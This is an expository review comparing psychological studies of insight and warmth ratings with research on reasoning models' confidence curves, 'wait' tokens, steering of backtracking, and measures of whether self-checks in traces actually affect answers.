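*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 scored each recording and trace from 0 to 2 on 28 features of reasoning. After an adjustment for length, models averaged 0.74 on "representational restructuring" and people averaged 0.47.

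The higher score for restructuring does not mean that models have more insights. The category covers any reformulation of a problem, whether or not the solver started with a wrong view or got stuck, and the problems were everyday ones, such as working out why a friend is slow to answer messages. Models also scored higher on 25 of the 28 features, perhaps because people who think aloud leave practised steps unsaid. If GPT-4.1 rates models higher on almost everything, the restructuring score is weak evidence of a difference specific to restructuring.

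When people failed, their reasoning became much less coherent, while failed model traces stayed almost as coherent as successful ones. Some people also said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." Li and colleagues suggest that models may produce locally consistent text by default. If so, a model could reach an impasse without any sign of it in the wording.

A model could also switch to a new interpretation before it writes anything, much as the solvers recorded by Nasvytis and Fan mostly named the trick after using it. The trace would then show only a correct first answer, and *AhaPro* would record no event. Its counts can therefore overstate restructuring when they include quick repairs and understate it when the change never appears in the text.

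## What do warmth ratings reveal about human insight?

Solvers may not mention a stall or a change of view, so psychologists have also asked them at regular intervals how close they feel to the answer. Researchers call these reports warmth ratings, as in the children's game of "colder" and "warmer". In 1986, Janet Metcalfe had people rate their closeness every 10 seconds on a 10-point scale while they worked on puzzles and anagrams. The ratings rose by no more than one point before 78% of the correct solutions, but tended to climb before wrong answers.

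This study had no ordinary problems for comparison, so it couldn't show that the flat curve was related to insight. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) added ordinary problems in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*.

### Puzzles compared with algebra

Each participant had a sheet of 3-centimetre lines running from cold to hot. Every 15 seconds the experimenter made a click, and the participant marked the next line. In the first experiment, 19 volunteers provided usable data on insight problems and on multi-step problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. In the second, 39 students provided usable data on insight problems and algebra exercises, with four minutes for each problem.

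In one insight problem, a gardener must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. The gardener can do this by planting three trees around a small hill and the fourth on top, since no arrangement on flat ground works. A typical algebra exercise was to factor x² + 6x + 9, which a student can do by a familiar procedure.

In the last minute before a correct answer, students' ratings typically rose gradually on algebra problems but hardly moved on insight problems until the student had the answer. Part of that final jump comes from the method, because students always marked the hot end of the scale when they reached a solution. Metcalfe and Wiebe therefore measured the rise from the first rating to the last one before the answer. If a student's ratings were 1, 2, 4 and 5 before an algebra answer and 1, 1, 2 and 1 before an insight answer, the rises would be 4 and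 0. A second version of the measure also accounted for time, so the same rise counted as steeper over one minute than over two.

For each student, they then compared every solved algebra problem with every solved insight problem:

G = (A − B) / (A + B)

A is the number of pairs in which the algebra problem had the larger rise, and B is the number in which the insight problem did. G averaged 0.35 with the time-adjusted measure and 0.32 with the plain one. In the first experiment, which used multi-step problems instead of algebra, the averages were 0.26 and 0.23. A value of 0.35 means that algebra had the larger rise in about two-thirds of the pairs. The two curves therefore show a tendency that many individual solutions did not follow.

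Students were also poor at predicting which insight problems they would solve. Before starting, they ranked the problems from most to least solvable. The correlation between ranking and success was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for insight problems, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet some insight problems were clearly harder than others. The share of all students who solved a problem predicted an individual's success on it well, with a correlation of 0.77. Students also expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%.

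Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no firm rule for what counts as an insight problem. They proposed that a problem should count as one for a particular person if that person's warmth ratings stayed flat and then jumped.

The warmth curve shows only coarsely how suddenly people feel closer to a solution. With 15 seconds between ratings, a rise that takes 10 seconds can look instantaneous. A measure based on the first and last ratings also can't distinguish a steady climb from a sudden jump that happens well before the answer.

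### Does warmth jump before an "Aha!"?

Puzzles and algebra differ in more than insight. A student who knows how to factor an expression also knows roughly how many steps are left, and that alone could make warmth ratings climb. Later researchers avoided this problem by using one kind of task and asking participants after each solution whether it had come with an "Aha!".

In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) showed 51 students 32 filmed magic tricks and asked how the magician did them. Each film lasted 15 seconds and ran up to three times, and the students rated their warmth on a 100-point scale between showings. Warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before solutions with an Aha and 0.3 points before the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

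Both rises are close to zero, so the study doesn't show that insights build up gradually. It suggests that people also had little sense of getting closer to the solutions they reached without an Aha. The test was weak because only 212 of the 971 solutions had enough ratings to analyse, and those had three or four each. Hedne and colleagues left out the last rating because people sometimes wait a moment before reporting a solution. With that rating included, the rises were 12.9 and 11.7 points, which still don't clearly differ.

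*Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) did find a difference, using word puzzles called remote associates. The solver sees three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and looks for a fourth that forms a compound with each ("horse"). Thirty-six people had 30 seconds per puzzle and rated their warmth from 0 to 4 about every five seconds. Over the last three ratings, warmth rose by 2.59 points before solutions with an Aha and by 1.43 before those without.

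This analysis included the last rating before the solution, which is the one most likely to mislead. A solver who found the word just as the rating screen appeared had to give a rating before announcing it, so some of the high ratings may come from people who already had the answer. The instructions also described an Aha as sudden, so the Aha reports and the warmth curves partly measure the same thing. The difference wasn't consistent either, because the two curves overlapped for puzzles that took exactly four ratings, though only 13 participants contributed to that comparison.

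In *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, Laukkonen and Tangen (2018) directly tested whether the two measures agree. They gave 80 students 20 verbal insight problems, allowed a minute for each, and asked for a warmth rating every 10 seconds. They counted a solution as sudden if warmth had not risen before it. Only 180 of the 631 correct solutions had the two warmth ratings needed to judge this.

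Students with more sudden solutions also reported more insights, with a correlation of 0.61, but anyone who solves more problems will tend to have more of both. For individual solutions, the correlation between suddenness and reported insight was only 0.08, and Laukkonen and Tangen concluded that the two measures agree little or not at all. However, students reported an insight after 75.6% of the sudden solutions and 50.8% of the gradual ones. If both measures are yes-or-no classifications, that gap implies a correlation of at least 0.2, so the 0.08 may come from a different way of coding the answers.

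Laukkonen and Tangen also explain how a real insight could follow a gradual rise in warmth ratings. A solver may feel steady progress with an approach that leads nowhere, then suddenly see that it is wrong and find the answer another way. The ratings would reflect the feeling of progress, although it had nothing to do with the solution.

They recommend replacing the ratings with a device that measures grip strength. The solver squeezes harder as the answer feels closer, squeezes with full strength at an Aha, and lets go if the solution comes without one. According to *Temporal Synchrony in Bodily Interaction Enhances the Aha! Experience* (2025), Laukkonen and colleagues later found that small changes in grip predicted how intense the Aha was. The continuous signal removes the gaps between ratings, but the solver uses the same squeeze to report closeness and to announce an insight, so it can't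 serve as an independent check on the announcement.

The original claim holds in a weaker form. People often solve puzzles without having felt close to the answer, and do so more often than with algebra. On verbal problems, a late jump in warmth makes an Aha report more likely. But in Laukkonen and Tangen's study, people also reported insight for about half of the gradual solutions, so the warmth curve can't define insight by itself.

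### Are insight solutions more often right?

In 2016, Carola Salvi and colleagues reported that solutions people attribute to insight are correct more often than those they attribute to analysis. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) lists studies with the same result for anagrams, rebuses, magic tricks, ambiguous pictures and remote associates. In the magic-trick experiment, 57% of solutions with an Aha were correct, compared with 37% of the others.

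Guessing may explain part of this gap in accuracy. People could submit answers they didn't believe in, and a guess seldom comes with an Aha, so guesses would mostly lower the accuracy of solutions without one. The gap therefore doesn't show that sudden solutions come from a better process.

The same experiment produced many false insights. Of 281 solutions with an Aha, 121 were wrong, although some of these may have been workable methods that the magician hadn't used. Average confidence in these wrong solutions was 74 out of 100, the same as for correct solutions without an Aha. People were also more likely to stick with a wrong answer if it had come with an Aha. When they later chose among four explanations, they picked the one closest to that answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for wrong answers without an Aha.

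People can have an Aha without solving the problem themselves. When participants in the remote-associates study failed and the computer showed them the answer, they reported an Aha 57% of the time, compared with 76% for puzzles they solved. Kizilirmak and colleagues also cite a finding by Danek and Wiley that surprise was more typical of Ahas for wrong solutions, while relief from tension was more typical of Ahas for correct ones.

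Metcalfe (1986) found a different kind of error, in which warmth climbs before a wrong answer. Hedne and colleagues suggest that those solvers were talking themselves into an answer that seemed good enough, because the experiment required them to feel certain before they responded. People can therefore reach a wrong answer through slowly growing conviction or a sudden false insight, so neither warmth pattern guarantees that an answer is right.

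### The Eureka heuristic

Laukkonen and several co-authors think people use the feeling of insight as a quick rule of thumb for deciding which ideas to trust. They call this the Eureka heuristic. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) gave an early version of the account, and *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) developed it.

According to McGuinness and colleagues, unconscious processes combine information and test possible solutions against what the person already knows. When a solution fits, the Aha draws attention to it and prompts the person to act on it without slower checking. The feeling should then be reliable only when the person's background knowledge is sound. This would explain why insight solutions are right more often than other solutions and why false insights are so convincing.

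If people treat the Aha feeling as evidence, an Aha about one thing might make something else seem true. Laukkonen and colleagues tested this with statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw 26 statements with anagrams and had 20 seconds to unscramble each anagram before seeing the answer. They then reported whether they had felt an Aha and judged how true the statement was. They rated statements whose anagram they had solved as truer than statements printed normally, whether or not the statements were true. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram had produced an Aha.

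Some of this could come from prior belief. A person who already thinks lithium is the lightest metal will find "iliuthm" easier to unscramble, so the solved statements may have seemed more plausible from the start. A follow-up on worldviews reduced this problem by giving anagrams to only half of the participants. According to The Psychologist, everyone read 15 statements, including one about free will, and that half had up to 15 seconds to unscramble the last word of each. In a second experiment with 676 people, some waited 10 seconds between the anagram and the full statement. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity* reports that the statements seemed truer only when they came soon after the aha moment. This fits the idea that people mistake the feeling for evidence about whatever they read next.

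McGuinness and colleagues looked for a similar bias outside the laboratory by reanalysing diaries from 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Each evening for two weeks, participants rated the creativity of the day's best idea from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it had felt like an Aha. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

| Ideas | First rating | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
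| Writers, without an Aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an Aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' Aha ideas received lower ratings when they were rated again. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that writers rely more on the Aha feeling because, unlike physicists, they have no established knowledge to check an idea against. But these ideas also had the highest first ratings, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same thing again. After the drop, the writers still rated these ideas above their others.

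A second study, with 100 people recruited online, compared self-ratings with an outside standard. On remote associates problems, answers that came with a stronger Aha were more likely to be correct. On a task that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, ideas that came with a stronger Aha tended to be more creative, but the strength of the Aha predicted people's own creativity ratings far better than the judges' ratings.

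### The Aha as a prediction error

The Eureka heuristic is about what the feeling does. *Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026), published in the journal *Cognition*, offers an explanation of what produces it. While people work on a problem, they also keep an estimate of their ability to solve it and of how long it will take. An Aha arises when they finish much sooner than they expected. In simplified form:

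prediction error = expected time − actual time

Someone who expects to need five minutes and finishes in one has a positive error of four minutes. On this account, people learn from the error that they are more capable than they thought. The error resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner receives and the one it expected, which would explain why an Aha feels so good.

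Two large preregistered experiments on problem solving found the predicted link between these errors and Aha moments. According to *The psychology behind 'Aha!' moments*, a summary by the education company InnerDrive, people first estimated how long an anagram would take them, and those who solved it much faster than they had estimated reported the strongest Aha. *Temporal Synchrony* cites related work by Moroshkina and colleagues, who found a stronger Aha when a problem seemed much easier after people solved it than before.

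The account would also explain why Wiley and Miller found the strongest Aha when the first move was already right, since a good first move makes a quick solution more likely. It also predicts a stronger Aha after a late jump in warmth, as in the remote-associates study, because flat warmth just before the answer implies that the solver expected to need more time.

The account has more trouble explaining the Ahas that people reported after the computer showed them the answer. These people had failed to solve the problem, so they had no reason to feel more capable. The account could still cover these cases if the relevant surprise is how quickly they understood the answer, but predicting that is different from predicting how quickly they would solve the problem.

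If the prediction-error account is right, an Aha depends on how well solvers expected to do. It can accompany a change in how they see the problem, but solving a routine problem quickly could also produce one.

### What a comparable measure needs

Warmth ratings are useful because experimenters collect them on a schedule, even when the solver has nothing to report. A comparable test for a reasoning model would measure how close it is to an answer throughout the trace, without relying on words such as "wait" or "aha". The measurements should be frequent enough to show whether a change came before or after such a word. They should also leave the rest of the reasoning undisturbed. This is easier with a model than with a person because an experimenter can copy a partial trace and question the model using the copy.

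The test also needs routine problems for comparison, like the algebra problems Metcalfe and Wiebe used, and it should include traces that end in wrong answers. In those traces, a model may get closer to its eventual answer without getting closer to the correct one, much as people's warmth ratings rose before their mistakes. Recording the probabilities of the eventual answer and the correct answer separately would distinguish a false insight from a real correction.

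## Does a model's confidence jump when it reconsiders?

An experimenter can draw a warmth curve for a model by cutting its trace at the end of each paragraph and recording the probability of each answer at that point. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can force the model to answer and directly read the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. Alternatively, a probe can estimate the probabilities from the model's activations.

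In three invented traces, the correct answer is B and the fourth paragraph opens with "Wait". The table gives the probability of B at every cut.

| Cut | Steady climb | Jump | Flat and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 25% | 10% | 95% |
| After paragraph 1 | 36% | 12% | 96% |
| After paragraph 2 | 48% | 11% | 96% |
| After paragraph 3 | 60% | 12% | 97% |
| After paragraph 4 ("Wait") | 71% | 85% | 97% |
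| After paragraph 5 | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| After paragraph 6 | 95% | 97% | 98% |

In the trace with the steady climb, confidence rises by 11 or 12 points in every paragraph, including the one with the "wait". Suppose that in the trace with the jump, confidence in C fell from 84% before the "wait" to 9% after it. The model has then changed its answer, as it should in a real change of mind. If C had been correct, the same curve would show a false insight. In the flat trace, the model favoured B before it wrote anything, so the "wait" was redundant for choosing an answer.

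Even the jump doesn't show that the "wait" caused the change. Finding out would take resampling from just before the word.

### How close is this to a warmth rating?

Neither the curve nor warmth ratings depend on what the solver chooses to mention. But warmth ratings measure how close people feel to a solution, often before they have one. A forced answer shows only what the model would answer at that point, so it can miss a promising change of method, as it did in Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digit problem.

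A model's confidence can also rise because of text it has already written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model that processes images answered 200 questions, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier output still in view. After one such round, its answers had a probability close to 1. A confidence curve may therefore rise late in a trace partly because the model has already stated the answer.

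The probability a model assigns to its own words is a poor substitute for the curve. Yang and colleagues found that small reasoning models wrote less probable sentences as a number game got harder, but more probable ones as a logic puzzle got harder. They suggest this is because the models restated the puzzle's conditions more often, and restatements are easy to predict.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) come closest to a warmth rating in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Each time a model proposed an answer in its trace, they added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Within traces, higher ratings were only weakly associated with stopping, with a correlation of 0.22 out of a possible 0.57. The rating measures confidence in an answer the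 model has already found, so it can't show whether the model felt close beforehand.

### Answers that researchers can read early

Boppana and colleagues plotted confidence curves for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Both have four options per question.

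Their probe combined activations from all the tokens so far. On MMLU, it predicted R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time reached only 32%, so not every token's activations contained the answer.

They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text up to each cut and predict which option the model would choose. This monitor could reply "N/A" if the text didn't indicate a choice. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, while the monitor became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods for R1 started low and rose at similar rates.

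To measure this, Boppana and colleagues smoothed each accuracy curve, took its slope in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the difference between the monitor's slope and the other method's. They call this average the performativity rate. A value near 0 means the answer became readable from the text about as fast as it did by the other method.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
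|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate largely reflects the probe's higher starting accuracy. If two curves finish at the same accuracy, the one that starts lower has to climb more steeply. The monitor starts low partly because it was told to reply "N/A" when in doubt. But R1's results on the two tests differ too much for this instruction to explain, since the monitor had the same instructions on both.

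Difficulty depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Answers that the probe could read early usually didn't change later. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. In one trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

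In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by forcing the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% includes tasks such as choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, it changed in about half of the traces.

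The unsmoothed curves were much less steady. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer switched away and back within three sentences about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and count a change only if it lasts. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) likewise warns that confidence at a single step can be high before the answer has settled. But smoothing would also erase a case where the model seriously considered another answer for two sentences and then rejected it.

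### Do reconsiderations coincide with shifts in confidence?

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, all of which they call inflection points. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this standard. The table shows the number of inflection points per 100 steps, where a step is a paragraph.

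| | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The counts support only the weaker claim that they are about twice as common when the model isn't confident throughout. The overall rates, 3.8 per 100 steps for R1 and 8.9 for GPT-OSS, imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of GPT-OSS's came from traces in which confidence never dropped below 90%.

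The other traces did not all contain a large shift either, since they would include one that rose gradually from 85% to 95%. Harder questions may also make a model both less confident and more likely to reconsider, even if individual reconsiderations don't follow its doubts. So the result is good evidence that these models reconsider more when they are less sure, but it doesn't show that a particular "wait" marks a change of answer.

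Boppana and colleagues tested that separately. They defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked at the ten steps after it.

For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but shifts were no more common after an inflection point than elsewhere. This fits the idea that R1's reconsiderations reflect a change that has already happened. However, the pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond.

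The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. According to the main text, inflection points tended to come before shifts on both tests, which would suggest that writing the doubt helps produce the change. In the appendix, reconsiderations on MMLU followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, while inflection points on GPQA-Diamond were less likely after a shift. Both accounts could be true if doubts and shifts cluster together and either can come first. But the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift required, and Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order.

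Noise may account for some of the inconsistency. The probes were trained on MMLU and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where the best probes predicted the final answer only 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. The definition of a shift also includes a model becoming more confident in the answer it already favoured, which would give it no reason to write "wait".

In individual traces, the text and the probe can match closely. On a question about what a line of Python 3 prints, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the text and the probe both changed to a new answer at around the same time.

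### "Waits" before and after the jump

*Oops, Wait* finds the jump first and then sorts the "waits" around it. At each point in the trace, the researchers compared the average probability of the correct answer over the four preceding steps with the average over the four following steps, and took the point with the largest increase as the jump.

They compared R1-32B, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, fine-tuned on about 1,000. Both are 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits", but an R1-32B "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points within the next 384 tokens. In s1.1-32B, only 1.6% of the early "waits" came before a rise close to 100 points. The smaller training set seems to have taught s1.1-32B to use the word without tying it as closely to progress on the answer as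 in R1-32B.

Every curve has a largest rise, so the method would find a jump even in the steady climb from the invented example. It also counts a "wait" thousands of tokens before the jump as rethinking, even if the "wait" had nothing to do with what followed.

Numerical answers can also make a gradual change look abrupt. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of the digits, so if each digit of a three-digit answer rose from 50% to 90%, the probability of the whole answer would rise from 12.5% to 73%. They tracked only the correct answer, so they would not detect a confident switch from one wrong answer to another.

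They describe their findings as correlational, but in one exploratory test they blocked the words that each model used more in wrong traces. Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in R1-32B but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% in s1.1-32B. The blocked words included "in" and "if" as well as "wait", so the test can't isolate the effect of reconsidering.

### What makes a model reconsider?

To test whether low confidence causes reconsideration, Cheng and colleagues directly changed the confidence of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. For each model, they separately averaged the activations after high and low ratings on the 0–9 scale, then used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction.

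Adding the confidence direction just after a model proposed an answer lowered the probability that its next word was a backtracking word, such as "wait" or "but", by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. A direction fitted to the difference between stopping and continuing changed the next word about as much but moved the ratings far less, so the confidence direction is less likely to simply encode the word "wait".

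This is the best evidence so far that the word responds to something inside the model, but it doesn't show that the reconsidering was useful. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average. Steering from a mid-trace answer onwards either removed about four later proposals or added about five, with little effect on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also caution that a model may normally use this direction less than it does under steering. Sometimes a model stops while still unsure, writing that it has already spent a long time on the problem.

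Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, and reconsiders more when its reasoning leads to a different answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", it was inclined to guess 2. It counted 3, but kept doubting the count.

Dang and colleagues measured each model's guess by having it answer every question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the model's final answer. On counting, logic and competition mathematics, responses were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further away. Their plots of finer comparisons show that the models took about equally long to reach a first answer whatever the distance, so most of the extra length came after that answer.

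Two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model tested the cause. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question once the model had reached its first answer. This shortened the text that followed by 31% to 53%, and accuracy changed little or improved. However, the model would need the question to make a legitimate check of its answer.

The other experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's guess without changing the question. They fine-tuned the model on statements giving either the right or the wrong answer to particular counting questions, and compared it with versions trained on statements about other questions. Training on wrong answers lengthened responses from 356 to 455 tokens, while training on right answers shortened them from 601 to 412.

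So a "wait" can reflect a real conflict inside the model even when its reasoning contains no error to correct. This can happen when sound reasoning contradicts a poor guess, and the model's guesses were often poor. R1 got 56% of one set of counting questions right without reasoning and 99% with it.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that even imprecise doubts are useful. They distinguish reactive corrections, which follow a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive ones, in which the model reconsiders a step when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful corrections were proactive.

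On average, only 24% of proactive doubts arose when the reasoning was wrong. That is better than chance only if the reasoning was wrong less than 24% of the time at comparable steps where no doubt arose.

Kim and colleagues also inserted doubts into failed traces from two base models. Phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?", which don't point to any error, led to a correct answer in about 15% of cases. When the researchers cut the traces 90% of the way through and added nothing, almost none led to a correct answer. They didn't test a neutral phrase for comparison, so the gain may not all come from the doubt.

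They then fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct traces, which the models had written after being told not to express doubt. The largest model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition fell from 80% to 43%. Again, they did not include a comparison with training on 800 ordinary traces, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the retraining itself.

Their theoretical argument gives a limit on how long a model that voices doubts should take to become nearly certain:

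E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

Here τ is the number of steps until the entropy of the model's answer falls to a low level η, and H₀ is the entropy at the start. At each step, the model generates an expression of doubt with probability at least ρ, and each one lowers the entropy by at least δ. With H₀ = 2 bits, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 190 steps.

The proof assumes that every doubt makes the model more certain, which is much of what needs to be shown. It also assumes that entropy never rises during the reasoning, but a useful "wait" may first have to raise it by making the model less confident in a wrong answer. Low entropy means only that the model has settled on an answer, which could be wrong.

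Kim and colleagues also claim that uncertainty can't affect later reasoning until the model puts it into words. Cheng and colleagues' steering results count against a strong version of this claim, because changing unspoken confidence altered the very next word. Writing the doubt down may still help the model act on it later.

### A jump without an insight

A curve can also jump for reasons unrelated to how the solver works. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a model on a million pairs of images, each showing a maze without its solution and then with the route marked by a red line. The model gradually changes the unsolved image into the solved one. Medeiros tracked what share of the route was visible as time t went from 0 to 1.

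None of the route had appeared by t = 0.68. The share that had appeared was 24.8% at t = 0.70 and 99.6% at t = 0.72. The route appeared along its whole length at once, at the same moment in all 20 mazes. Medeiros compares this to a "eureka" moment after a period of hidden work.

The training method suggests a simpler explanation. The model learns from blends of the two images:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

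where x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one. In such a blend, a point on the route changes steadily from white to red, and is pink halfway. Its green and blue values fall in proportion to 1 − t. A detector that counted a point as red only when both values were below 30% of their maximum would find almost nothing until t = 0.70, then nearly everything one step later. Medeiros recorded 50 steps, so 0.70 and 0.72 are neighbours. The paper also describes a faint pink route before t = 0.3, long before the supposed breakthrough.

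The fixed timing is a reason for doubt. If the model were getting stuck and then seeing the maze differently, harder mazes should take longer.

Forced answers can create the same illusion when researchers record only the most probable option. If B rises from 49% to 51% and C falls from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer changes from C to B even though each probability has moved by only two percentage points.

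## Does the model use its self-corrections to compute the answer?

In one trace, a model calculates the side of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches, and then writes, "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately." It takes the square root of 2 to eight decimal places and gets 4.14 again. When Zhao and colleagues altered the steps of this check, the model's confidence in its answer barely changed.

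A confidence curve for this check would also be flat, but we couldn't tell from it whether the model would have relied on the check if its earlier working had been wrong. An experimenter has to change the text to find that out.

### The True-Thinking Score

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is Zhao and colleagues' measure, from the first section, of how necessary (N) and sufficient (S) a step s is for the model's answer. They alter a step by shifting its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If y* is the answer the model gave after its full trace, and P is the probability of that answer when the model must reply straight after the step, then:

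N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, s altered)

S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, s altered)

TTS = ½(|N| + |S|)

Because of the absolute values, a misleading step can score as high as a helpful one.

The table applies the formula to the invented double-check of 48 × 25 from the first section and to a real check by NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Nano. That model had to simplify sec x / sin x − sin x / cos x, and it had already found the answer, cot x, when it went through the algebra again.

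| | Useful check (48 × 25) | Decorative check (cot x) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, \|N\| | 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Sufficiency, \|S\| | 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| True-Thinking Score | 0.305 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹² |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, the cut-off for a decorative step. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super. These shares cover every kind of step, and most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, so the shares don't show how many self-corrections are decorative.

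A low score can also mean that the problem was easy. If a model can answer from the question alone, altering any one step will leave its confidence near 100%, even if it would need steps like it on a harder problem. Most of MATH is easy for current models, so the shares of low-scoring steps may be lower on harder problems.

The score is a poor test of the decision to reconsider. The sentence "Wait, let me reconsider" contains no numbers, so Zhao and colleagues would delete it and make the model answer immediately. The model would have no chance to carry out a better method, as in Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digit problem, so the sentence would score close to zero.

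Once a model has written a trace, it seems able to answer without the low-scoring steps. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super's traces and had the model answer from the rest, it mostly kept its accuracy on MATH. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy. However, the model may have needed some of the low-scoring steps to find the others.

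They also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own traces, shortened in the same way. The model still got 88% of MATH problems right, using an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. The paper gives this reduction as 66%, but it is one third.

### Making a model use a check it ignored

Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained planted errors, the self-check was correct, and the model still gave a wrong answer. They then added their steering direction to the model's activations on the check. At the most effective layer, this led the model to the correct answer in about 51% of the cases. An ignored check can therefore contain information that the model is able to use. Because the 51% is the best result across layers, it is an upper estimate, and it doesn't measure how often models use their checks without steering.

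Two related tests compared the effect of the direction with that of a random one. When a Qwen model had ignored an error planted in a step, adding the direction made it answer wrongly in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. When the model had followed the planted error, subtracting the direction corrected 56% of its answers, but a random direction also corrected 27%. The first test is stronger evidence that the effect is specific to this direction, because almost any disturbance to a faulty step can help.

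### Does the model reason or copy the last line?

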